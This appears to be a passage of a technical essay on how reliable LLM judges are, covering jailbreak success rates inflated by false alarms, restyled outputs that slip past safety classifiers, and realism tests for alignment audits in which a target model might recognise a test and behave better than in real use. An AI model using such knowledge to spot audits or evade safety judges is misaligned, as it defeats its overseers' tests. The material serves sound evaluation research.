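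The hard outputs still matter most for ASR, because an attempt is reported as a success when a judge flags its output. But all four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the result is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do with a careful prompt.

Averaging the four judges' scores didn't help much. The averages showed no clear correlation with the human ratings, probably because the judges shared many of their errors. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge's accuracy fell far below its usual level.

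For the same reason, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. The paper measures agreement as 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that flag an output and H is the binary entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but mostly contradicted the human labels.

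The researchers also tried keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%, for a J of 0.4. They chose those requests using the same human labels, so the gain would probably shrink on new data. A benchmark of easily judged requests may also leave out the subtler harms that testers most need to measure.

### How false alarms become successful attacks

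Testers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any output the attack produced. The more outputs an attack produces, the more likely it is to be counted as successful by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, which is a TNR of 0.999. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless outputs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% for 10 outputs, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. Real errors cluster on certain requests, so the chance would grow more slowly, but an attack that makes thousands of attempts can still score well without producing anything harmful.

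*A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts for false positives by multiplying each attack's reported attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N (BoN) had the highest reported ASR and the lowest adjusted one. For example, an attack with a reported ASR of 90% and a precision of 0.3 has an adjusted ASR of 27%, while an attack with a reported ASR of 60% and a precision of 0.7 has an adjusted ASR of 42%.

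This adjustment can only lower a success rate. It doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed, and the study couldn't estimate their number because people rated only flagged outputs. If an attack tends to produce harm in a form the judge misses, its true success rate could be higher than reported.

The paper also recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct, as in the labelled data, the probability that at least one of five flagged outputs is harmful is 0.71, again assuming independence. But if the model never complies with a request, every flag on that request is false, and collecting more makes a false success look better supported, so someone still has to read the flagged outputs.

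### Changes of style alone

Attacks change many things about an output at once. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed only the style. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs with human labels and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. The table gives the false negative rate (1 − TPR), the share of harmful outputs that each judge called safe:

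| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful outputs in their original form and 18 in story form, an increase too large to be due to chance. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, but it is less certain that this increase is not due to chance.

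Part of the effect is a shift in threshold. The HarmBench classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories, 14% instead of 22%, so its J fell less than its miss rate rose, from 0.66 to 0.50. WildGuard's J fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. Llama Guard 3 raised more false alarms on stories, so a team that switched between these judges could reach opposite conclusions about whether storytelling makes a model less safe. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberately manipulating outputs could make some judges miss every harmful one.

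*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports similar inconsistency beyond dedicated safety classifiers, based on tests of four judges on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and agent behaviour. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks, and changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause failures.

### Whether the items are hard for people too

There is strong evidence that people can agree on how to label restyled text, so the judges' low accuracy on it is unlikely to reflect ambiguous items. Eiras and colleagues had someone relabel the rewritten outputs without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the old ones on 100% of the bullet-point versions, 99% of the news versions and 100% of the stories.

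The evidence is thinner for attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers labelled 2,370 outputs and hired people to label the other 4,272. The hired labellers first took a quiz of ten examples. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.85 if those 90 had the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. People tend to agree more when they review existing labels than when they label independently, so the true figure may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to account for judges that are right 57% of the time.

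Different definitions of harm may explain some of the errors. The human raters counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. HarmBench's rules exclude vague or minimal answers, so its classifier could apply those rules correctly and still disagree with the raters. But a stricter or looser definition would mostly act like a different threshold and should leave the AUC fairly high. JailJudge's AUC of 0.48 to 0.64 suggests that this judge, at least, has trouble separating harmful responses from harmless ones at any threshold.

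### Changes in the judge itself

A validation can also go out of date because the judge changes. Many testers use judges that run on a developer's servers, and the developer can update the model without changing its name. Mazeika and colleagues released a classifier with fixed weights partly because closed models can change without notice and might not be available a year later. Bavaresco (2025) likewise warns that if OpenAI retrains or retires a GPT model used as a judge, later comparisons can become invalid or impossible.

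Even an update that leaves J unchanged can move the reported score. Suppose 60% of a system's outputs are acceptable. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 passes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 62% of them. After an update, its TPR is 0.80 and its TNR is 0.90. J is still 0.70, but the judge now passes 52%, so the score falls ten points even though the system hasn't changed. Newer versions aren't necessarily better judges, either, as the order-swapping tests of MiniMax's models showed.

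A new prompt template can have as large an effect as a new model, but testers are more likely to regard it as a minor edit. For example, a structured prompt more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.6's TPR on agent runs. A TPR measured with one template may be a poor guide to the TPR with another.

Other evaluation settings can also change the judge's input. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the tested model's output could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under older scoring methods that searched for set phrases. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens (word fragments) so that results from different papers would be comparable.

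If a judge changes, testers can still compare two systems by keeping the old outputs and scoring both systems again with the new version. This makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't show that the new version is right. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of test items can reveal an unannounced update. Using a judge with fixed weights avoids such updates, but the outputs it scores can still change. The HarmBench classifier's weights have stayed the same since 2024, but this didn't help it classify the outputs of newer models.

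### What a breakdown by condition reveals

A single accuracy figure combines all these conditions in whatever proportions the validation set contains. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits it into eight figures. Four cover the kinds of error a judge has to notice: invented facts, reversed logic, overclaims and omitted qualifications. Three cover whether the judge stays correct when the style, length or order of the answers changes, and the last covers whether its explanation supports its verdict.

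To measure these separately, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer to each question and a flawed version containing one planted error. The judge then chose the better answer. Most judges scored above 90% on most conditions, so the researchers also built a harder set of 139 pairs, without using the judges' mistakes to select them. In this table, guessing would score 50% in the first three columns and 25% in the last, which requires the right choice in both orders:

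| Judge | Overall | Invented facts | Omitted qualifications | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% | 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% | 51.1% |
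| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% | 38.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy was 51.1%, about what guessing would give. But when one answer contained an invented fact, it preferred that answer almost three times out of four. To reach 51.1% overall, it must have been right on about 64% of the 70 pairs with reversed logic or overclaims. A tester who used it to check factual claims would get systematically wrong verdicts, and couldn't tell this from the overall accuracy.

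In the omissions column, which rests on only 30 pairs, none of the seven judges was clearly better than chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was significantly worse. Li and colleagues emphasise that Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini come first in this column despite ranking low overall, but both models' 95% intervals include 50%, so they may have been guessing. The judges may prefer an answer that sounds more confident without its qualification. Some of the omitted qualifications may also be unimportant, since the correct verdicts come from how the pairs were built and not from human raters.

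The way a test set is built can also change which judge looks best. On another hard set, made up of pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, Haiku beat Sonnet on omissions by 70.5% to 59.2%, but it no longer led on the independently built set.

Deliberately misleading material can also reverse rankings. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, Haiku was right 73.1% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 61.5%. On JudgeBench-Pro, which adds misleading cues to such pairs, Haiku fell to 29.7%, below Llama at 32.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell much less, from 84.8% to 67.1%. Judges' rankings on resistance to order effects were more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 between the six benchmarks.

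Breaking down scores by question type also helps when a tester wants to replace a judge with a cheaper model from the same family. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 60.7% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. But across all JudgeBench pairs, GPT-4o chose correctly in both orders 51.1% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 35.7%.

Safety judges need the same checks. Hu's *Safety-Flag* combines seven safety benchmarks into one balanced set and publishes the individual verdicts of ten moderation models, so that others can group them as needed. The main obstacle is the number of labels required. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 labelled items. Measuring both TPR and TNR that precisely for each of 20 model-attack pairs would take about 3,800, so most testers will have to choose a few conditions, starting with those where the outputs they want to judge differ most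 from the validation data.

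## When a discriminator's chance-level accuracy is read as success

A judge that can't tell two classes apart normally makes a score meaningless, but some evaluations count this inability in favour of the tested system. To find out whether a system writes like a person, a tester can train a discriminator to separate the system's text from human text and measure how often it fails. The tester knows where each text came from, so nobody has to label the texts by hand. But as with the discriminator in a GAN, 50% accuracy on a balanced set could mean either that the two kinds of text are alike or that the discriminator is broken.

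### Telling suggested emails from real ones

This method is called *adversarial evaluation*. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tried it on the model behind Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests short answers to emails. Human rating was difficult because people weren't allowed to read the users' messages. The researchers kept the reply generator fixed and trained a separate neural network on pairs of an email and a reply, half with the real reply and half with one sampled from the generator.

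The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time, for a J of 0.25. Its scores depended heavily on length, so this accuracy may not mean that the generator was fairly close to human writing. It gave longer replies higher scores even when they were incoherent. Among replies of the same length, it favoured rarer wording, such as "Ya" over "Yes".

Both cues match known weaknesses of the generator, which produced the wrong mix of lengths and relied on stock phrases. But a developer could correct both without making the replies more useful. Kannan and Vinyals acknowledge they had no evidence that a system that fools the discriminator more often would do better with human raters.

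### Four situations with known results

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) tested whether a discriminator could tell human replies from those of chatbots trained on film subtitles. Their score, *adversarial success*, is 1 minus the discriminator's accuracy, so a chatbot whose replies are indistinguishable from human ones gets 0.5. They point out that a discriminator that labels at random, or always gives the same label, also produces 0.5.

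They therefore built four situations in which they knew what a perfect discriminator would score:

| Examples labelled "human" | Examples labelled "machine" | Correct adversarial success | Result from a constant or random discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Dialogues made of random utterances | 0 | 0.5 |
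| Human dialogues | Human dialogues with each reply replaced by the utterance that followed it | 0 | 0.5 |

The *evaluator reliability error* (ERE) is the average distance between the measured and the correct adversarial success, with all situations weighted equally. A constant or random discriminator gets (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25, so an ERE of 0.25 is chance level, although it might look tolerable to someone who assumes that the worst possible value is 1.

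The first two situations can't expose a weak discriminator. If both classes come from the same source, any discriminator should be right about half the time. These situations are still useful for catching mistakes in the test itself, such as a formatting difference between the two sets of files. If a discriminator gets 0.5 in both, all of its ERE comes from the last two situations, and its average error rate there is twice its ERE. This makes it possible to translate the published values into accuracy:

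| Discriminator | ERE | Implied accuracy in the last two situations | Implied J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | 0.250 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Simple classifier using single words | 0.232 | 54% | 0.07 |
| Neural network, utterances joined together | 0.209 | 58% | 0.16 |
| Neural network, utterances encoded separately and then combined | 0.193 | 61% | 0.23 |
| Classifier combining neural and word features | 0.152 | 70% | 0.39 |

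The first of the four trained discriminators was barely better than guessing, and the best was wrong about 30% of the time. Li and colleagues used the third, with an ERE of 0.193, for their main results because it learns directly from the text, although the fourth was more reliable.

An average over four situations also hides where the errors occur. Random utterances are often off topic, while the displaced replies in the last situation are usually on topic and only out of sequence. A discriminator that caught every random utterance but couldn't detect displaced replies at all would have an ERE of 0.125, better than any published value.

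### Comparing replies with random ones

The third discriminator did much better on actual chatbot output, where its accuracy was usually above 90%. It probably recognised the chatbots by their dull, repetitive wording and relied little on whether a reply fitted the conversation. If so, a system could fool it by varying its wording.

This apparently happened when the researchers changed how a chatbot chose its words. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next word. *Sampling* draws each word at random according to its probability, so the text is more varied but contains more mistakes. Sampled replies fooled the discriminator 37.2% of the time, compared with less than 10% for every other system. But some were irrelevant or ungrammatical, and one consisted mostly of the word "objects".

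Li and colleagues therefore added a check in which a discriminator must distinguish a system's replies from human replies drawn at random from other conversations. A reply that fits its conversation should be easy to distinguish from a random one.

| System | Adversarial success | Accuracy against random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps several likely sentences while writing) | 0.037 | 94.2% |
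| Greedy decoding | 0.049 | 94.5% |
| Reranking by how well the reply predicts the message | 0.073 | 95.3% |
| Reranking with a penalty for common replies | 0.090 | 88.0% |
| Sampling | 0.372 | 67.9% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training, a reward for each word | 0.098 | 95.2% |

They conclude that the sampled replies fooled the discriminator through randomness, not quality. The conclusion is probably right, but the check is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A system that answered every message with "I don't know" would also score high, because its wording alone would distinguish it from random human replies. A high score therefore doesn't show that the replies are relevant.

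The results also lack a score for real human replies, but the published values allow a rough estimate because the third situation used for ERE is nearly the same comparison. The discriminator's implied average accuracy over the last two situations is 61%, so it can't have exceeded about 73% in the third unless it did worse than chance in the fourth. Real human replies might therefore have scored little better than the 67.9% for sampled ones. Reading the replies gives stronger evidence against sampling.

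Adversarial success can also be a poor measure of how much a system has improved. In a comparison on 200 items, crowdworkers preferred an adversarially trained chatbot 62% of the time and one of the reranking systems 18% of the time, and the rest were ties. Yet the two systems' adversarial success differed by at most 2.5 points, and sampling scored far above both.

### Realism win rates in alignment audits

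Adversarial evaluation has reappeared in safety testing under another name. In an automated *alignment audit*, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer environment. Testers watch whether the *target*, the model under test, misbehaves. A target that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, so testers want to know whether audit transcripts can pass for transcripts of real use.

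Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured audit realism with the *realism win rate*. A judge model is given one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, is told that one of them is a synthetic test, and ranks them by realism. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic, so, like adversarial success, it equals 1 minus the judge's accuracy.

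The researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding tasks that tempted it to tamper with tests. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything, and rose to 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

They also compared real transcripts with each other. The average win rate over all such pairs has to be 50%, because every pair has one winner and one loser, but the rate can differ between kinds of transcript. As the judge, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank real chats with harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. An audit about a harmful request may therefore get a low win rate because of its subject, even if the simulation is flawless.

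Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used the same prompt, but a second copy of the target served as the judge. The real transcripts were 20 chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 20 coding sessions. In their *critique refinement* method, another copy of the target criticises the auditor's drafts, and the most realistic draft goes into the audit. This raised the win rate for all four targets in the main experiment:

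| Target and judge | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

A judge that is right 98% of the time is clearly detecting a difference, so these low win rates aren't ambiguous in the way that 50% would be. But the difference could be in the subject matter, so the researchers also had the auditor re-create 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. Even with the task held constant, no single method brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so much of the gap must come from the simulation.

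In a separate experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked ordinary audits as more realistic than real transcripts 66% of the time, and refined audits 83% of the time. If the transcripts were alike, the rate would be about 50%, so Haiku was responding to some difference but ranking the two kinds in the wrong order. Its J went from −0.32 to −0.66, so by this measure refinement made the audits easier to tell from real transcripts.

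Whether that matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A target that finds audits more realistic than real transcripts has little reason to treat them as tests, and Haiku's rate of voicing suspicion of a test fell from 24% to 2%. But the audits' high win rate with Haiku doesn't show that they resemble real transcripts. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the refined audits as more realistic only 11% of the time.

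Using the target as the judge makes sense for finding out whether that model can recognise a test. However, critique refinement also uses the target to select what goes into the audit, so some of the gain may come from fitting the audit to that model's preferences. The fall in voiced suspicion is evidence of a real improvement, because other models scored it. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the realism judgments. Their main results use ordinary audits as an artificial baseline but don't compare real transcripts with each other.

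### A win rate with both comparisons

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, included both comparisons. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them, to see whether the target would do more than the user had asked. They compared 90 such audits, built from ten sessions, with 30 other real sessions, a third of which contained misbehaviour so that misbehaviour alone wouldn't identify an audit.

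The win rate was 0.42 for the audits and 0.43 for the ten original sessions. Another 90 audits, which the auditor invented from scratch for the same scenarios, had a win rate of 0.29. Judging by the real sessions, 0.42 was about as high a win rate as this judge would give on this material. Without that comparison, it would have suggested that the audits looked slightly artificial.

The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, separated real sessions from wholly invented audits only weakly, scoring them 14 points apart. The continued audits scored 1.2 points below their original sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points below to 1.5 above. At the lower end of that interval, they would be more than a quarter of the way to the invented audits, and the 14-point gap is itself uncertain because it comes from only ten sessions.

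Another problem is that each audit transcript included the real part of the session as well as the invented continuation. Since 92% of the variation in win rates was between sessions, the judge may have based its rankings mostly on the real part. The invented audits can't rule this out, because they contain no real part. A better control would attach an obviously artificial continuation to the same sessions and check that the win rate falls.

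Without such comparisons, a win rate of 50% could come from a flawless simulation, a judge that guesses, or a judge that always picks the first transcript when the order is random. These invented figures show how the comparisons change its meaning:

| Tested audits | Real sessions of the same kind | Obvious fakes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | The judge detects crude fakes and finds no difference in the tested audits |
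| 50% | 50% | 50% | The judge can't detect even crude fakes, so the result is uninformative |
| 50% | 65% | 5% | The tested audits look less realistic than real sessions of their kind |

Even the first result doesn't rule out subtle differences, because a judge can spot crude fakes and still miss good ones. Testing the judge on fakes of graded quality would show roughly how good a fake has to be before the judge misses it.

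### Held-out accuracy as a statistical test

Statisticians use the same idea to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. In a *classifier two-sample test*, the tester labels each item by its source, trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, any classifier will predict the held-out labels no better than a coin toss. The number of correct predictions on m independent items then follows a binomial distribution with mean m/2, and the accuracy has a standard error of 0.5/√m.

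With 100 held-out items, the tester would reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the sources are the same if at least 59 verdicts were correct. With 1,000 items, 527 would be enough. The items must be held out because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data and look accurate even when the sources are identical.

Rejection is fairly strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may be trivial. In one variant of their test, Kissane and colleagues hid one audit among many real chats, and the judge sometimes picked out the audit because it was longer. That difference in length reflects the choice of chats more than the audit's realism.

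Failing to reject chance-level accuracy is much weaker evidence that the sources are alike than rejecting it is that they differ, partly because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. A classifier that is right 55% of the time would reach the 59 correct answers needed to reject chance in only about 24% of tests with 100 items, but would reach the 527 needed in about 93% of tests with 1,000.

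More data doesn't help if the classifier can't represent the difference between real and generated items. Let P(A) be the probability that a real item falls in the set A that the classifier calls real, and Q(A) the same probability for a generated item. The classifier's J is P(A) − Q(A). The largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all possible sets is the *total variation distance* between the two sources, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. J is therefore a lower bound on this distance. The J of 0.25 for Smart Reply means that the distance between real and generated replies was at least about 0.25, but it could have been close to 1.

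A tester who wants to argue that two sources are alike should therefore try several strong classifiers and choose between them using different data from the final test, as with choosing a threshold. When Ahlqvist and colleagues picked the most realistic of several audit branches for Sonnet 4.6, the chosen branch's win rate was 25.8% on the comparisons used to pick it and 17.6% on others.

The binomial formula also assumes independent items. Lim and Neo's 90 audits and 30 real sessions yield 2,700 comparisons, for which the formula gives a standard error of about 0.01. A win rate of 0.42 would then be eight standard errors below 0.5, and the test would firmly reject the hypothesis that the audits resemble real sessions. But the comparisons come from only ten original sessions, which themselves scored 0.43. Lim and Neo avoid this mistake by comparing each audit with its own original session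 and treating the session as the unit of analysis.

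## Tests with inputs whose correct verdict is known

Testers can check a discriminator by having it compare real sessions with each other, or with obvious fakes, because they already know what it should find. They can do the same for any judge. In a *known-answer test*, testers build each input so that only one verdict is correct, so they don't have to label ordinary outputs by hand. They can also rerun the same items later to see whether the judge has changed.

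Many of these tests use *matched pairs*, two items that are alike except for one change. Four kinds of test are common, and for each of them there is a useless judge that would pass:

| Test | Correct response | What confirms it | Failure it catches | Useless judge that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical answers | A tie | The texts match exactly | Inventing a preference | One that always ties |
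| An edit that preserves quality | Same verdict | People compare the versions | Reacting to irrelevant features | One that never changes its verdict |
| An edit that alters quality | Different verdict | People compare the versions | Overlooking relevant changes | One that changes its verdict after any edit |
| A planted fault | The item is flagged | A program or an expert checks the item | Missing a kind of error | One that flags everything |

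### Identical answers

The small signal a light sensor gives off in complete darkness is called its dark current. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a judge's preference between two identical answers. The judge can reply A, B or tie, and only a tie is correct.

In one test, two judges compared answers to 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public set of prompts with better and worse answers. The sample included 17 prompts from each of the set's six categories. For each prompt, the judges compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, and then with a worse answer of similar length. The second comparison measures whether a judge can tell a better answer from a worse one. Each judge made both comparisons with a neutral judging prompt and with a strict one, under which it was to call a tie unless one answer had a material advantage.

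| Judge and prompt | Preferences between copies | Better answer chosen | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

All four combinations passed the test with copies. To count as useful, a judge also needed a lower bound of at least 75% on the second comparison, and both judges missed this with the strict prompt. Qwen3.6 missed by half a percentage point and the threshold is only a working choice, so it may well be good enough.

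With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5's ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons, and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. A judge that always tied would never prefer one copy to another, but it would never pick the better answer either. Some of Qwen2.5's ties may be defensible, because the strict prompt included an instruction to ignore small differences. The strict prompt didn't help Qwen3.6, whose ties rose from 3 to 14 and wrong choices from 23 to 28.

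A judge can also fail the test with copies and still be useful. When the researchers ran the same prompts on gpt-oss-120b, the model with the neutral prompt chose the better answer 89% of the time, more often than any judge in the table. But it preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. The upper 95% bound on that rate is 6.0%, so the judge failed the study's limit of 5%, though its true rate could easily be below that limit.

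A judge that makes no errors on 102 pairs may still have a nonzero error rate. After n pairs without an error, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.9% for 102 pairs. A tester who wants a bound below 5% needs at least 59 pairs without an error.

Usami and colleagues count blank answers separately. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical ordinary text, but it stated a preference in all 80 comparisons between two empty answers or two answers made only of spaces. Pooling these results gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which is misleading because the rate on ordinary text was zero. The false preferences between blank answers matter if the system under test sometimes returns a blank answer and the software passes it to the judge. However, the 80 comparisons repeated only two prompts, so they are weaker evidence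 than their number suggests.

A judge can pass both tests overall and still do poorly on one category of prompts. On another 485 prompts, a Qwen3.5 judge with the strict prompt never preferred a copy and chose the better answer in 80% of comparisons. On prompts that tested precise instruction following, it chose the better answer in only 38%.

### Separating content from position

A judge that recognises copies may call two identical answers a tie and still favour the first answer whenever the texts differ. To detect this, testers can use pairs of answers that are worded differently but equally good, so that a tie is still the correct verdict, and show each pair in both orders.

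For each of ten tasks, the researchers wrote a list of five requirements, then made pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Across the two orders, a judge can pick the same answer twice (a preference for content), pick the same position twice (a preference for position), or state a preference in one order and tie in the other. Each of these one-sided pairs contributes one preference in two verdicts, so

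preference rate = content share + position share + ½ × one-sided share

The 60 pairs gave these results:

| Judge | Same answer both times | Same position both times | One-sided | Tie both times | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same preference rate but need different remedies. Counting a win only when the same answer wins in both orders would remove 58 of Llama-3.1-8B's 60 false preferences but leave 27 of Qwen2.5-14B's.

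Those 27 may not all be errors. The answers met the same requirements, but nobody checked whether readers found them equally good, and one might be clearer than the other. The researchers had planned a similar test with benchmark answers but left it out of their results because nobody had confirmed that those answers were equivalent.

Short programs make equivalence easier to establish. For 96 small programming problems, the researchers wrote a reference solution, an equivalent solution with different code, and a faulty one. Each problem allowed only a limited set of inputs, so they could run all three programs on every possible input, almost 52,000 in total. Three judges called every equivalent pair a tie in both orders. Qwen3.8 also chose the correct program over the faulty one about 96% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b always did. This shows that a judge can treat equivalent programs as equal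 and still prefer a correct program to a faulty one, although the problems came from only eight simple templates.

### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

The two measures proposed by Chen and colleagues, invariance S and sensitivity R, apply the same idea to a judge that scores one item at a time. Let J(x) be the verdict on item x, and let T(x) be the item after an edit. Then

S = P[J(T(x)) = J(x)], over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

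R = P[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], over edits that change it

A constant judge has J(T(x)) = J(x) for every edit, so the condition in S always holds, the condition in R never does, and (S, R) = (1, 0). If a judge changes its verdict after every edit, J(T(x)) never equals J(x), so (S, R) = (0, 1).

Any summary that treats S and R symmetrically, such as their average or Youden's J, therefore gives these two judges the same score. If the judge's task is to detect which edits matter, R is its true positive rate and 1 − S is its false positive rate, so J = S + R − 1, which is 0 for both judges.

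In the study's test on overstated scientific claims, some edits broadened a claim, for example by changing "adults with migraine" to "people with migraine". Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The edits that should make no difference changed the formatting, register or clause order.

A language model deciding which edits matter might miss the same ones the judges miss, so people made the final decision. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family screened them. Three human annotators, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, then decided whether the second sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence supported. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 85% of the time.

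In the human check, a majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict. Without the check, about one in seven of these edits would have had a wrong or doubtful label. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to preserve the verdict passed. Many of the rejected edits added length by padding sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but make a claim. In one batch of 46 length edits, annotators judged that 67% changed the claim.

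A software filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether adding descriptive detail changes what a sentence claims. The researchers therefore dropped both kinds of length edit, so S doesn't cover padding, one of the better-known weaknesses of LLM judges.

Comparing judges on R alone would reward judges that change their verdicts too readily. If one judge has an S of 0.20 and an R of 0.85, and another has an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.40, the first has the higher R but barely distinguishes edits that matter from edits that don't. The researchers therefore asked each judge for a graded score, applied their own cut-off, and compared R only where S was at least 0.90:

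| Judge | S | R | S + R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.264 |

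The matching is loose because S only has to exceed a minimum. For example, Nemotron has a higher R than Gemini, but Gemini separates the two kinds of edit slightly better overall. GLM's scores were coarse enough to allow only two usable cut-offs, which may have lowered its R. The best of the seven models missed 44% of the changes that people had confirmed, but most of the seven are small and cheap, and stronger models might do considerably better.

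On average, the judges changed their verdict on 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but on only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge. All seven judges were more sensitive to edits that broadened a claim than to edits that made it sound more certain. Reordering the clauses, which shouldn't affect the verdict, changed it in 8.4% of cases.

### Planted faults in clinical work

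R counts any change of verdict, whereas a planted fault tests specifically whether the judge flags the faulty version as wrong. GridWM-Judge planted faults by changing a simulated world so that a successful run failed. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did the same with AI agents that look up laboratory results and order treatment in a simulated patient-record system.

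The study started with 193 correct runs. Agents produced 137 of them, and the rest were scripted, mainly because the agents had produced few usable medication orders. A program then made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted fault. There were eight kinds of fault, such as using another patient's number or multiplying a dose by ten. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as a different order of fields. Six open-weight models judged every run separately.

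The main measure is *paired discrimination*, Δ. If the judge flags only the faulty version in b₁₀ pairs and only the correct version in b₀₁ pairs, out of n pairs in total, then

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Pairs in which the judge gives both versions the same verdict add zero to Δ. Δ therefore equals the share of faulty versions the judge flags minus the share of correct versions it flags, which is Youden's J over all the pairs.

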